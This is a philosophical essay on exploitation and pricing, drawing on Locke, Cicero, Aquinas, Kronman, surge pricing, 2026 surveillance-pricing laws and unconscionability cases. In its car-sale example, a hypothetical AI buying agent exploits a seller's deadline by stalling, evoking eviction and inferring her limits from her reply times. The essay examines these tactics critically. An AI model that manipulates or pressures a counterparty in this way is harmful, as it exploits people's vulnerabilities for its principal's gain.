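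In *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* (2026), an article for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, the researchers also report that participants on the left and the right both understood exploitation as an unjust use of power to gain at someone else's expense. They say this vindicates the left's criticism of economic relations. That conclusion goes too far, because the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick could have accepted the definition and still denied that employers' power over workers is unjust.

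People can share a concept and still disagree about where it applies. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2026) traces moral disagreement to different assumptions about who is vulnerable. Two people might give the same answers about mugs but disagree about delivery drivers.

People in the survey may take a monopoly as a sign that the price is unfair. That could explain why power matters by itself, even if "exploitation" ordinarily means only unfair gain. It less easily explains why power adds more when the scenario already describes unequal gains.

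The results are much less informative about whether exploitation is a distinct wrong. The researchers asked participants how exploitative each sale was, not how wrong it was, and Ferguson himself thinks that some exploitation is permissible. They also designed the survey to study the features that theories are built from, not to test the theories. Pölzler and Paulo (2021), in *Thought experiments and experimental ethics*, observe that researchers who run studies of this kind rely heavily on thought experiments but rarely consider what role these play. A philosopher uses the case of the two shop workers as a step in an argument. Readers who share her reaction can still ask whether it is justified, and they can't settle that with a survey.

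### A rule about prices

If exploitation is just unfair terms, the car buyer can avoid it with a single instruction to his agent, such as never to pay less than 95% of what similar cars sell for, which is $7,220 here. As long as it paid at least that much, the agent could use whatever it learned from the seller's messages. If Ferguson is right about consent, the buyer doesn't need a price limit. His agent must not lie to the seller, rush her into a mistake or threaten to withhold anything he owes her, but it may pay her $4,500 if she knows what she is doing.

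Neither rule is enough if using someone's weakness can wrong them even when the terms are fair. Suppose the seller asks for $7,750, and would get it if she had more time. The agent learns about her deadline and stops replying until Thursday night. It then describes what an eviction is like and offers her $7,600, which she accepts. She gets the full market price, but she has spent two days worrying so that the buyer could save $150.

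Many people would say that the buyer's agent treated her badly. A defender of the price rule can answer that frightening people for money is wrong, and that we don't need a theory of exploitation to explain why. This answer is good if the agent talks about eviction, but it works less well if the agent only waits, because waiting is an ordinary part of bargaining. If the agent had spent the same two days checking the car's service history, she would have had no complaint, so her objection has to be that it waited because it knew she was running out of time. It is much less clear that this objection is serious when she has been paid the market price than in the sale at $4,500.

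## Price gouging, surge pricing and personalised prices

The woman selling her car could appeal to a market price of $7,600 because most people who trade cars are in no hurry. After a hurricane or in a famine, nearly everyone is desperate at once, which raises the market price of what they need. John Locke's *Venditio*, a short paper written in 1695, considers whether a seller may charge that price.

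### Corn for Dunkirk and an anchor at sea

*Euvoluntariness and just market exchange* (Guzmán and Munger, 2013) works through Locke's examples. A merchant of Danzig sends out two ships loaded with corn. One lands at Ostend, where corn sells for 5 shillings a bushel. The other lands twenty miles away at Dunkirk, where there is almost a famine and corn sells for 20. Locke thinks the merchant may charge 20 shillings in Dunkirk, as long as he charges every buyer there the same price. If he charged less, other people would buy his corn and resell it at the full price. He also takes a risk whenever he sends out a ship, and if he can't charge high prices in some ports to make up for his losses in others, he will stop trading.

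The resale argument is weaker than the risk argument, because the merchant could sell each household one bushel at 10 shillings, and a hungry family would probably eat it rather than resell it.

Locke gives a different answer when there is one buyer and one seller. In Guzmán and Munger's version, a man owns a horse that would sell for £20 at the nearest market, but he is fond of it and wouldn't part with it for less than £40. A stranger who urgently needs a horse would pay £70. The just price is £40, so the stranger gets the whole £30 of surplus. Similarly, if a ship has lost all its anchors in a storm and meets another with one to spare, the other ship's captain may charge only what he would charge someone who wasn't in distress.

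The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Locke to mean that the captain should pay the going rate. Its figures of £100 and £5,000 for the anchor are its own, not Locke's. On Guzmán and Munger's reading, the seller may charge for the risk he would run by sailing on without a spare, whatever anchors sell for in port. If he has a long voyage ahead in a bad season, the just price might be £1,000. This is close to Aquinas's rule that a seller may charge for his own loss but not for the buyer's need.

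Guzmán and Munger argue that the same rule applies in reverse when the seller is desperate. The car buyer would then have to pay the most that the car is worth to him, which is $7,800, or $200 above the market price. That seems too demanding. They concede that the rule, taken literally, would condemn ordinary haggling, and suggest that the highest just price falls gradually towards the seller's own valuation as the buyer becomes more desperate. A simpler rule would be to agree on a price that the parties could have reached if neither were in trouble, which for the car is between $7,400 and $7,800.

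Locke therefore lets a seller charge a price that need has raised for everyone, but not raise the price for one person because of her need. A starving family in Dunkirk is as desperate as a captain without an anchor, but Guzmán and Munger explain that competition keeps any one merchant in Dunkirk from charging a hungry customer more than the others do. (They accept the harsh implication that, for Locke, even starvation wages are just if employers compete for workers.) But a merchant with the only corn in town could hold some of it back and charge everyone 20 shillings. He would treat Thomas and Richard alike, yet still use their hunger much as the anchor's seller might use the captain's distress.

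Even when a seller has a monopoly, though, having to charge everyone the same price can protect the neediest customer. Suppose a stall sells water that costs it $4 a bottle, and five customers would pay at most $10, $12, $14, $16 and $30. The stall earns most by charging $12, when four people buy and it makes a profit of $32. The customer who would pay $30 is close to collapse, but she pays only $12 because a higher price would lose the stall enough sales to reduce its profit. She loses this protection if the other customers become as desperate as she is, or if the stall can identify her and charge her more.

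### Price gouging

Price gouging is an example of the first problem. In *Price Gouging*, Giberson quotes Zwolinski, who defines it as raising the prices of necessary items after an emergency to levels that appear unfair or exploitative. *Crisis Prices*, a later article, also includes goods that aren't necessities, and uses the term without assuming that gouging is wrong.

Most people do think it is wrong. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked the public about a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels after a storm, and a large majority called the increase unfair. The store raised the price for all its customers, so the public seems stricter than Locke, who would allow the increase if other shops were charging as much.

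Zwolinski (2008), in *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, argues that the public is largely mistaken in three beliefs about gouging: that laws against it are justified, that it is wrong even if it should be legal, and that it reflects badly on the gouger's character. Part of his defence again uses the non-worseness claim, applied to people who sell at high prices after a disaster, and the rest concerns how high prices benefit everyone else.

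High prices affect who gets the goods. Suppose a shop has ten generators that normally cost $800, and forty people want one. At $800, the first ten people in the queue get them, and some may only want to watch television. At $2,000, most people who want a generator for the television will go without, which leaves more for people who have to refrigerate medicine. High prices also encourage people to buy one bag of ice instead of three.

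High prices also attract supplies. Imagine a man who lives 300 miles away and could buy twenty generators for $800 each. If a truck, fuel and lost work cost him $5,000, or $250 per generator, he has to charge $1,050 to break even. He will stay at home if the law limits him to $880. If he can charge $1,500, he makes $9,000 and twenty more households have power.

Jeremy Snyder, whose account of exploitation appeals to basic needs, replied in 2009. According to Giberson, Snyder grants that markets generally allocate goods efficiently, even after a disaster. His objection to gouging concerns fair access to essential goods. An efficient market gives the generators to the people who will pay most, who may not be the people who need them most. If a generator costs $2,000, a rich person can buy one to watch football, but a diabetic neighbour with $1,000 in the bank can't buy one to keep her insulin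 cold.

Snyder makes a good point, but a price limit doesn't ensure fair access either. If the shop has to keep the price at $800, the generators go to people who live nearby, have time to queue or know the owner. The shop could do better by asking customers what they need a generator for, or selling only one to each household. Giving everyone cash wouldn't help much while there are only ten generators, because people would use the money to bid against each other. It would help more once trucks began to arrive with more.

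The supply argument gives the man with the truck a better defence than it gives the local shop, whose generators were already on the shelf when the storm hit. Charging $2,000 for them brings no more generators to town that week. A shopkeeper might answer that the chance of high prices made it worthwhile to keep ten in stock through years of good weather. If so, a price limit would leave fewer generators for the next storm. It is hard to say how large this effect is without evidence about what shopkeepers do.

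Zwolinski's defence doesn't commit him to defending every high price. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Exploitation at the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, he calls Locke's view fairly compelling, including the claim that a seller can overcharge a desperate customer. The man with the truck could point to his costs, his risk and the shortage to justify charging $1,500. If he sees that a customer has insulin to keep cold and asks her for $3,000, none of these explains the extra $1,500, and her paying it won't bring in more generators.

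### Surge pricing

Ride-hailing apps such as Uber use software to raise fares when demand is high. The software compares how many people in an area want rides with how many drivers are free nearby, and may also use forecasts based on the weather or time of day. It then multiplies the usual fare by a number that goes up as cars become scarcer.

Suppose a trip normally costs $20. When a concert ends, 100 people want rides and only 60 cars are free. Every $2 added to the fare deters five passengers and brings in three more drivers. At $30, a multiplier of 1.5, there are 75 passengers and 75 cars, so everyone still willing to pay gets a ride. If the fare had stayed at $20, 40 people would have had no car. Many of the others would have waited longer, because when few drivers are free, the app has to send them from further away, and they spend more time driving without a passenger.

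This is the argument for price gouging in a much faster market, and it works well after a concert but badly if a flood has closed the roads and no more drivers can get in. Suppose 200 people want to leave at the usual $20 fare, and each extra dollar puts off only one of them. To match passengers to the 60 cars already there, the fare has to rise to $160, eight times the usual amount. The increase brings in no extra cars, so it mainly determines who gets the existing ones, and people with little money lose out.

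The software may not be able to distinguish the flood from the concert if its only data are the numbers of passengers and cars. A company can limit the multiplier during emergencies, but it then needs another way to assign cars, such as giving priority to people on their way to hospital. The limit does less harm in a flood than after a concert, because a higher fare would not have brought in more drivers during the flood anyway.

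The economist Juan Camilo Castillo used Uber's data to estimate that surge pricing leaves passengers better off overall than uniform fares would, but drivers and the company slightly worse off. His estimates depend on a model of how people would behave under uniform fares. Even if passengers gain on average, someone trying to escape a flood could lose a lot.

In 2025, by contrast, Oxford researchers who worked with drivers and union organisers reported that drivers' pay fell and Uber's share of the fare rose after the company introduced dynamic pricing in Britain. Their data came from drivers, so they didn't depend on the company's account. But they compared pay before and after the change, and other things, such as the number of drivers looking for work, may also have changed. Both findings can be right, since they concern different pricing systems and different comparisons.

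If surge pricing depends only on the area, two strangers who order the same trip from the same corner pay the same fare, as Thomas and Richard do in Dunkirk. An app could also use its data about each of them to charge more to the one who is less likely to refuse.

### Estimating what each buyer would pay

In personalised pricing, a seller uses personal data to estimate the most each customer would pay, and charges that amount. If the water stall could do this perfectly, it would charge its five customers $10, $12, $14, $16 and $30. Its profit would rise from $32 to $62, and the customer who would pay only $10 would now get water. But all five would pay their maximum, so the stall would take the entire surplus.

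Personalised prices can help poorer people. Suppose a hotel has two empty rooms, each of which costs it $40 to provide. One traveller would pay up to $150 for a room, and a poorer one would pay up to $70. If the hotel has to charge them the same price, it makes a profit of $110 by letting one room at $150 and only $60 by letting both at $70, so it charges $150 and the poorer traveller goes without a room. If it can tell them apart, it can charge $145 and $65. Both travellers are then $5 better off than at $150, and the hotel makes $130 instead of $110.

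Now suppose the hotel normally charges everyone $90. At midnight, an airline cancels a woman's flight. The hotel's software infers from her location and search history that she is stuck at the airport and can't reach another hotel before morning. She would pay up to $400, so the hotel charges her $390. She takes the room and is $10 better off than if she had slept on a bench, but $300 worse off than if she had paid the usual price. Unlike the poorer traveller's discount, the surcharge doesn't provide a room to anyone who would otherwise have gone without one.

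Locke's rule forbids both the discount and the surcharge if it requires everyone to pay the same, but only the surcharge if it merely forbids charging a person more because she is in distress. The second version seems better, because the first would deny the poorer traveller her discount. But the second is harder to apply, because a reservation price depends on both how much money someone has and how badly she needs the good. A rich traveller who can choose among five hotels may refuse to pay more than $95, while a poor woman whose child is in the hospital next door might pay her last $200. Software that tracks reservation prices would therefore charge the poor woman more.

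Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, compares online shopping to his experience of haggling in Istanbul's bazaars, where sellers know more than customers. He expects AI agents to increase this advantage by letting sellers use detailed records of each shopper's behaviour to set individual prices. But he accepts that prices that change with demand can benefit shoppers, for example by falling when business is slow.

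The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, is worried about customers who can't easily go elsewhere. National Law Review's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing* lists some of the agency's examples. A hotel might charge a guest more because it knows she is travelling to a funeral. A delivery company might raise its prices for someone who, judging by his data, can't leave home to buy food. A ride-hailing company might charge a passenger more because she seems to be having a medical emergency, or because she hasn't installed a rival's app. In each case the company charges more because the customer is less likely to refuse, although the passenger without the rival's app needn't be in any distress.

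### Disclosure rules and bans

The FTC used these examples in a policy statement it proposed on 19 August 2026. The commissioners voted 2–0 to invite comments on it until 18 September, according to Mondaq's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement On Personalized Pricing* (2026). The statement is based on the idea that shoppers reasonably expect to see the same price as anyone else at the same place and time. This is almost Locke's rule about Thomas and Richard, except that the FTC treats it as a fact about what people expect. Where shoppers do expect equal prices, a business that personalises prices would have to disclose that it does so, on what basis, and which kinds of data it uses.

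As the National Law Review explains, the FTC is not proposing a ban, because Congress hasn't given it the power to prohibit personalised pricing in all circumstances. The FTC has also left open whether a personalised price can be unfair even when the seller fully discloses it.

Disclosure helps a customer who can close the app and try another hotel. The woman at the airport doesn't have that option, so from a notice that her price reflects her cancelled flight, she would only learn why she was paying $390. A rule based on what shoppers expect may also weaken over time, since people who get used to personalised prices will stop expecting to pay the same as everyone else.

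New York passed the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act in 2025. MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws* reports that industry groups challenged it on free-speech grounds and that a federal judge upheld it. California instead amended its antitrust law to stop competing firms from using a shared pricing algorithm in anticompetitive agreements. That addresses a different problem, since firms can use an algorithm to keep prices high for everyone without knowing anything about individual customers.

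In 2026, several states restricted the use of personal data to set prices, which critics call surveillance pricing. Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) reports more than 100 state and federal bills on data-driven pricing that year, and new laws in Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey. Maryland's law, which took effect on 1 October, covers only large food retailers and food delivery services (Greenberg Traurig, *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*). New Jersey's law covers groceries and other goods but doesn't take effect until August 2027 (National Law Review, *New Jersey Enacts Laws Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and Consumer Cost Protections*, 2026). That law defines surveillance pricing to include charging different prices to groups as well as to individuals.

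New York's legislature passed a ban on surveillance pricing, the One Fair Price Act, on 4 June 2026, according to EPIC's *New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026). It would let the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026). But Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it when its sponsors appealed to her in a Bronx Times opinion piece, *Governor Hochul*, written after a Senate hearing that summer. Cities have started to act too, first Seattle in September and then New York City. The New York City Council voted 44–5 for its own ban, with penalties of up to $1,000 for each violation, according to Wilkins's *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*.

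A ban on using personal data would stop the hotel from charging the stranded woman $390, but could also stop it from offering the poorer traveller a room for $65. The sponsors of New York's bill say it would preserve legitimate discounts, such as those for older people and loyalty scheme members. Exceptions like these help only people in a recognised group, and the poorer traveller may not belong to one.

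Lawmakers could instead let sellers use personal data only to lower a price, but sellers could still choose the starting price. The hotel could advertise every room at $400 and give almost everyone a discount of $310, while the woman at the airport gets $10 off. National Law Review's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) describes the FTC's warning against a similar trick, in which a seller calls something a "special price" after using a customer's data to make it higher than it would otherwise be. So a rule that allows only discounts needs some independent evidence of the ordinary price, such as what most customers have recently paid.

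The debate over these laws is mostly about what companies charge consumers. In the car sale, the buyer's agent instead personalises what the seller is paid, by estimating the least she would accept and offering a little more. A dealer who bought hundreds of cars this way would be doing much the same as the hotel at midnight, but a law about the prices consumers pay would probably not help the people who sold him their cars too cheaply.

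## Profiting from superior knowledge

The hotel can charge a stranded traveller $390 because its software has information about her cancelled flight. Traders have long profited from knowing more than the people they deal with, and philosophers were arguing more than two thousand years ago about whether this is permissible.

### Grain for Rhodes

In the third book of *On Duties* (*De Officiis*), the Roman statesman Cicero imagines an honest merchant who brings grain from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine, when food is selling for enormous prices. On the way, the merchant passed several other grain ships heading for the island. Cicero asks whether he should tell the Rhodians about them or keep quiet and sell his grain for as much as he can.

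Cicero gives the two sides to two Stoics, Diogenes of Babylon and his pupil Antipater. Diogenes thinks a seller must disclose the defects the law requires him to and must not deceive anyone, but may otherwise get the best price he can. He argues that the merchant wrongs no one, since he charges no more than his competitors. Antipater answers that people are born to serve human society, and that the merchant would be hiding from hungry people that relief is on its way. Diogenes replies that not telling someone a thing is different from concealing it. He isn't telling Antipater the nature of the gods, which would be worth more to know than the price of wheat, but he isn't concealing it either. When Antipater appeals to the fellowship nature has created among people, Diogenes asks whether it abolishes private property, in which case we should give everything away instead of selling it.

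Cicero sides with Antipater. He accepts that silence isn't always concealment, but says it is when someone wants to profit by keeping others from learning something those others would benefit from knowing. This is a good answer to the remark about the gods, since Diogenes doesn't profit from Antipater's ignorance of them.

Cicero's verdict is also less demanding than Diogenes suggests. Suppose a family eats one measure of grain a day, and the price is 20 coins a measure but will fall to 8 when the ships arrive in three days. If the family buys a month's supply without knowing about the ships, they pay 600 coins. If the merchant told them, they would buy three measures at 20 and the other 27 at 8, paying 276 in total. He could still charge a high price for the grain they need now. He would lose only the extra 324 coins they would have paid for grain they could safely have bought later.

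But Cicero's definition of concealment covers more than grain. The woman selling her car would benefit from knowing that the buyer would pay up to $7,800, and he keeps this from her for his own profit. Cicero seems willing to count this as concealment, because he says that an honest buyer or seller will name a price only once. He also describes how Quintus Scaevola asked the owner of a farm to name his price, said the farm was worth more, and paid him an extra 100,000 sesterces. Yet most people don't think everyone who haggles is dishonest, and Cicero concedes that if all pretence and concealment were fraud, very few deals would be free of it.

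Aquinas considers the same merchant and judges him more leniently. In the translation on New Advent, he argues that a hidden defect makes a thing worth less now than it seems, whereas the arrival of other merchants will make the wheat worth less later. He concludes that the merchant doesn't act unjustly by saying nothing, since he sells at the price he finds, though telling the buyers or lowering his price would be exceedingly virtuous.

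The distinction between now and later is hard to maintain, because wheat that will be cheap on Thursday is worth less today to anyone who can wait. Aquinas also says we must sometimes give people helpful information, for instance when nobody else can help them. The merchant may be the only person in Rhodes who knows about the ships, but Aquinas doesn't discuss whether this exception applies to him.

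### News of peace in New Orleans

In the US Supreme Court case *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), the buyer knew more than the seller. A British naval blockade had kept tobacco cheap in New Orleans during the War of 1812. On the night of 18 February 1815, according to the Court's record, three men brought news from the British fleet that American and British negotiators had signed a peace treaty at Ghent.

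Kronman (1978), in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, describes what happened next. The brother of one of the three men told Organ, a local merchant, and took a share in the profits. Soon after sunrise, Organ agreed to buy 111 hogsheads of tobacco from Laidlaw's firm. The firm's representative asked whether there was any news that might affect the price, but it isn't clear whether or how Organ answered. At about eight o'clock a handbill announced the peace. The price of tobacco rose by 30 to 50 per cent, and the firm refused to hand over what it had sold.

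Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Organ had no duty to share news about outside circumstances that could affect the price. He thought such a duty would be hard to limit when both sides had equal access to the sources. But he added that neither side may say or do anything to mislead the other, and the Court ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether Organ had done so. The case therefore supports silence less strongly than its reputation suggests, because not answering a direct question can itself mislead.

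Laidlaw also probably lacked equal access to the news. Anyone in the city could in principle have spoken to the three men, but only if he knew they had come from the fleet.

### Kronman's argument from the cost of searching

Kronman wanted to explain why courts let people like Organ keep quiet but often protect people who make mistakes. For example, if a builder makes a mistake adding up his bid and the customer notices, the builder can usually withdraw it, even after the customer has accepted it.

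His explanation is economic. Everyone is better off when people in the market find out quickly that the value of something has changed. A farmer who doesn't know that tobacco is about to rise may plant peanuts instead. A shipowner who hasn't heard about the peace may agree to carry cotton from Savannah to New York, then have to pay his way out of the contract to carry tobacco from New Orleans. People won't spend money looking for such news if they have to give it away as soon as they find it. The right to stay silent is in effect a property right, which rewards them for looking.

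Kronman would therefore protect information that someone acquired deliberately, by spending time or money he would not otherwise have spent, as a stock analyst does when studying a company's accounts. A businessman who overhears a conversation on a bus acquires information casually, and a duty to share it would hardly reduce how much people overhear.

By this test the merchant must tell the Rhodians about the ships, since he saw them for free on a voyage he was making anyway. Kronman's rule agrees with Cicero's verdict, but for a different reason. If the merchant had paid 500 coins for a fast boat to count the ships, he could have kept quiet, although the Rhodians would have known just as little and lost just as much. A defender of Kronman can rightly say that nobody would send out the boat if they couldn't profit from what it found, but the Rhodians gain little from the search if the merchant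 says nothing when the boat returns.

The test works badly for a seller who pays to find out what is wrong with his own goods. Suppose a house dealer pays an inspector $400 and learns that the beams have termites. He acquired this information deliberately, so he may apparently keep it to himself. Kronman could reply that owners have their own reasons to look for termites, so they would keep looking even if they had to tell buyers. This seems right about someone who lives in the house, but less so about a dealer who inspects it only to decide what to charge. Cicero and Aquinas can condemn the dealer more simply, for selling a house he knows is worse than it seems.

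Another difficulty is that some information creates wealth and some only moves it from one person to another. Kronman acknowledges this distinction, but argues that in an economy that produces goods as well as trading them, news like Organ's also affects what people produce. News of the peace certainly did, but Organ heard it only a few hours before everyone else, and it is hard to believe that any farmer changed his crop in that time. Most of what Organ stood to gain by hearing it early was money that Laidlaw would lose.

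*Mistake in Contract* combines the two distinctions. It argues that the law should protect information that creates wealth if someone acquired it deliberately, but should require disclosure if someone searched for information that only moves wealth around. There is no economic need to protect either kind of information when people find it by chance. This seems better than Kronman's simpler rule, because a race to learn something a few hours early uses up effort without making anyone else better off.

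Judges don't seem to follow Kronman's rule. *Common Law Disclosure Duties and the Sin of Omission*, a study of court decisions, found that courts were no more likely to require disclosure of casually acquired information than of information someone had searched for. Unequal access to the information wasn't a significant factor either. Courts were more likely to require disclosure when a defect was hidden or when the parties had a relationship of trust. The result about hidden defects fits Aquinas, who says that a seller must disclose them but needn't point out an obvious defect, such as a horse's missing eye, provided he asks a fair price. The study doesn't show that courts would be wrong to adopt Kronman's rule.

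### What telling her would change

The grain and the tobacco are both examples of knowing more about the market. There are at least four advantages that one side can have, and the car sale can illustrate each of them:

- **The goods.** The seller knows that the gearbox is about to fail.
- **The market.** The buyer knows that the factory is about to stop making this model, which will raise the price of used ones.
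- **The other party's limits.** The buyer's agent has worked out that the seller would accept $4,000.
- **Reasoning.** The agent and the seller can both see the same 300 past sales on a website. She takes the average and asks for $7,600. The agent notices that the few cars with mileage as low as hers sold for about $8,300, and accepts at once.

A party who knows more about the goods or the market can remove that advantage with a single sentence. If the seller says that the gearbox is failing, the buyer can get a quote for the repair and take the cost off the price. The buyer can also be the one who knows more. Aquinas says that someone who knowingly buys gold from a man who thinks it is copper acts unjustly and must make up the difference.

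But if the agent told the seller that she would accept $4,000, it would be telling her something she already knew. Cicero describes a lawsuit against a man who sold a house without mentioning a legal burden on it. His lawyer argued that he didn't need to, because the buyer had once owned the house and already knew about the burden. The car seller is in a similar position to that buyer. She might learn that the agent had seen through her bluff, but she would still have to sell by Friday.

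The buyer could instead reveal his own limit. If the seller knew that he would pay up to $7,800, she might hold out for more. But he could still refuse to go above $4,500, and she couldn't risk losing the sale by calling his bluff.

It would help more to tell her in advance how the agent finds out what people will accept. Suppose it makes lower offers to sellers who reply within a minute. If she knew this, she could wait an hour before answering. *Uncovering the Secrets of the Common Law* describes a theory by the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele that would support requiring this disclosure. Scheppele thinks courts will require people to disclose deep secrets, which the other side doesn't suspect, but not shallow ones, which the other side suspects and could ask about. Organ's secret was shallow because Laidlaw's representative suspected there might be news. The agent's method would usually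 be a deep secret, because hardly anyone suspects that the speed of her replies could cost her money.

Even this remedy is limited, because an agent that can no longer use reply times might infer the deadline from something else. To protect her, a rule would have to stop the agent from using what it learned about her limits, or restrict the price it could pay.

Knowing the other side's limits isn't always harmful, though. If a buyer would pay at most $4,300 and the seller would take $4,000, they may fail to make a deal because each holds out for too much. An agent that knew both figures could suggest $4,150. (What private information is worth to an AI bargainer is a question for experiments, and whether someone who knows of a weakness deserves more blame is a separate matter.)

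### Disclosing an argument

If a seller already has the facts but an agent reasons better about them, the agent would have to disclose something other than those facts to remove its advantage.

The buyer's agent might tell the seller its conclusion, that cars like hers sell for about $8,300. She could check this against the website, and she would probably ask for more. But Kronman argues for allowing silence because a buyer who had to share the results of his research with the other side would have less reason to do any. This argument is strong if the buyer paid an expert $500 to study the market, but much weaker if his agent did the same work for three cents' worth of computing. Even if he also pays a monthly fee for the agent, the estimate looks casually acquired by Kronman's own definition if he would have paid that fee anyway to have his emails answered.

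Another option is to require the agent to disclose everything relevant. In the earlier example of the woman who sold her car for $5,500, the agent chose true but discouraging facts about the market, and she might have held out for more if it had also told her the encouraging ones. But an agent with this duty could send her 300 sales records and forty articles and leave her no better informed. *Taking Information Seriously* points out that disclosure can distract people from more important information.

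The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think that mandated disclosure generally fails. Whalen, in *Professor's book examines mandated disclosure*, reports that they suggest it may be the "least successful regulatory technique in American law", and gives the example of the 15,000 words presented to an iTunes customer before a 99-cent download. According to *Disclosure as Distribution*, they also hold that disclosure rules are unjustifiable if they cost more than they are worth, even if they help naive people who deal with sophisticated ones. One could reply that it matters who pays. A rule that costs car dealers $100 and saves an inexperienced seller $90 might still be worth having. But this reply assumes that she understands what the dealers tell her, and she may not if they have sent her forty articles.

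The agent could also warn her that it negotiates much better than she does. A seller in no hurry could then get advice, use an agent of her own or refuse to bargain. The woman who needs the money by Friday may not have time to do any of this.

The usefulness of a duty to disclose also depends on the remedy for breaking it. Kronman notes that a person who breaks the duty usually doesn't owe damages, but the other party can get out of the contract. That would suit the seller whose low-mileage car is worth $8,300, because she could sell it to someone else, but not the woman who has already spent part of the price on rent. *Disclosure* distinguishes duties, which make silence a legal wrong, from responsibilities, which reward speaking up but don't treat silence as a violation.

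### Cicero, Kronman and Wertheimer

Wertheimer's test concerns the price, not what the parties disclose. Fair market value is what informed traders would pay, so the grain merchant may keep quiet about the ships as long as he charges what the Rhodians would have paid if they had known about them. The table compares the three tests. Its entries for limits and reasoning extend all three beyond their original cases, and Kronman didn't apply his to AI agents.

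| Advantage | Cicero | Kronman | Wertheimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner knows of a defect from using the goods | Tell the buyer | Tell the buyer | Lower the price to match |
| Merchant happens to see the grain ships | Tell the buyers | Tell the buyers | Charge the informed price |
| Merchant pays a boat to look for them | Tell the buyers | May keep quiet | Charge the informed price |
| Agent infers the seller's lowest price | Telling her changes little | May keep quiet if the search was costly | Ignore her limit and pay market value |
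| Agent reasons better from shared facts | Tell her the conclusion | May keep quiet if the analysis was costly | Pay what competent traders would |

If a costly search for the seller's limits only moves money from her to the buyer, *Mistake in Contract*'s version of the rule would require him to disclose what he learned, but she would gain little from it. Wertheimer's test protects her better because it requires the buyer to pay $7,600. He then can't profit from knowing that she would take $4,000, whether or not he tells her that he knows.

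Wertheimer's test is less clear when an agent sees something that nobody else in the market has. Suppose the agent works out from public documents that the factory will close and that the car will be worth $9,500 in a year. If the traders in the hypothetical market know the documents but draw only ordinary conclusions from them, $7,600 is still a fair price. If they draw every conclusion that the best reasoner could, nobody may ever profit from thinking harder than others.

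We should probably imagine traders who are competent but not exceptional. By that standard, the woman who overlooked the value of her low mileage has a complaint, since most dealers would have noticed it, but a seller who failed to predict the closure doesn't. The standard would change as capable agents became common. Once most buyers had an agent that could predict the closure, their bids would take it into account, and a buyer who paid only $7,600 would be paying less than market value.

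## Unconscionability and undue influence in law

The woman who sold her car for $4,500 might ask a court to undo the sale. In *Unconscionability and the Code*, Leff (1967) lists what an ordinary contract needs: parties with the legal capacity to make one, their agreement, and something given on each side. Her sale has all three, and the standard defences don't help her, since nobody lied to her or threatened her and the sale was legal. She needs a doctrine that lets courts refuse to uphold a bargain because it is unfair, and the main one is unconscionability.

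### The American rule

In the United States, the rule on unconscionability is in section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial law that states enact. If a court finds that a contract or clause was unconscionable when the parties made it, the court may refuse to enforce the contract, drop the clause or limit its effect. The section doesn't define "unconscionable", and Leff complained that it makes clear only that the word is pejorative.

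Leff blamed the drafters for failing to distinguish procedural unconscionability, which lies in the bargaining, from substantive unconscionability, which lies in the terms. Section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code doesn't specify whether a court should look for one, the other or both. Under a 1941 draft, terms would apparently stand if both sides had deliberately bargained over them. But Leff thought the draft left unclear what should happen to someone who, like the car seller, understood a harsh term but was too weak to change it.

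The section aims to prevent "oppression and unfair surprise", not to disturb the way superior bargaining power has allocated risks, according to the official comment printed beneath it (D.C. Council, 1963).

The best-known American case is the D.C. Circuit's *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co* (1965). Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on instalments from a store in Washington, under a contract that spread each payment over everything she still owed for. Suppose a customer owes $100 on a bed and $300 on a stereo, and then pays $300. Under the clause, she still owes $25 on the bed and $75 on the stereo, so the store can take both if she misses the next payment. If the store had credited the bed first, she would own it.

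Williams had reduced her debt to $164 when she bought a stereo for about $514. She was supporting seven children on $218 a month from the government, and the store knew this because the figure was on the back of her contract. When she fell behind, the store tried to take back everything she had bought since December 1957.

Judge Skelly Wright held that courts could refuse to enforce such contracts. He described unconscionability as "an absence of meaningful choice" for one party, together with terms that unreasonably favour the other. He sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether Williams's contract met this description.

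Wright's definition resembles Wertheimer and Zwolinski's suggestion that exploitation needs a defect in the process as well as unfair terms. His first condition, the absence of meaningful choice, also sounds like Valdman's condition that the weaker party could not reasonably refuse. But Williams could have done without a stereo, so her better complaint is that the clause was obscure and she may not have known she was risking her other furniture. Meaningful choice covers both understanding and alternatives, and the car seller lacked only alternatives. Wright says that a gross inequality of bargaining power can remove meaningful choice, though this is hard to reconcile with the official comment.

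She also haggled over the price herself. In 1996 the legal scholar David Slawson claimed that, in thousands of decisions under the Code, courts had found only standard terms unconscionable. Russell's *Unconscionability’s Greatly Exaggerated Death* gives her more hope, because it documents American judges striking down or rewriting payday loans, overdraft fees and mortgages over their prices and interest rates. This shows that courts will look at a price, but it is less helpful for a price that two strangers agreed by exchanging messages, since lenders mostly use printed forms.

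### Poor and ignorant sellers

English judges developed a similar rule in cases about heirs who needed money and sold their future inheritances too cheaply. In Fry v Lane (1888), two brothers of small means had sold their expected shares in an uncle's estate. The judge held that a court would set aside a sale by a "poor and ignorant" person for considerably less than the property was worth if the seller had no independent advice. The buyer could keep the deal only by proving it was fair.

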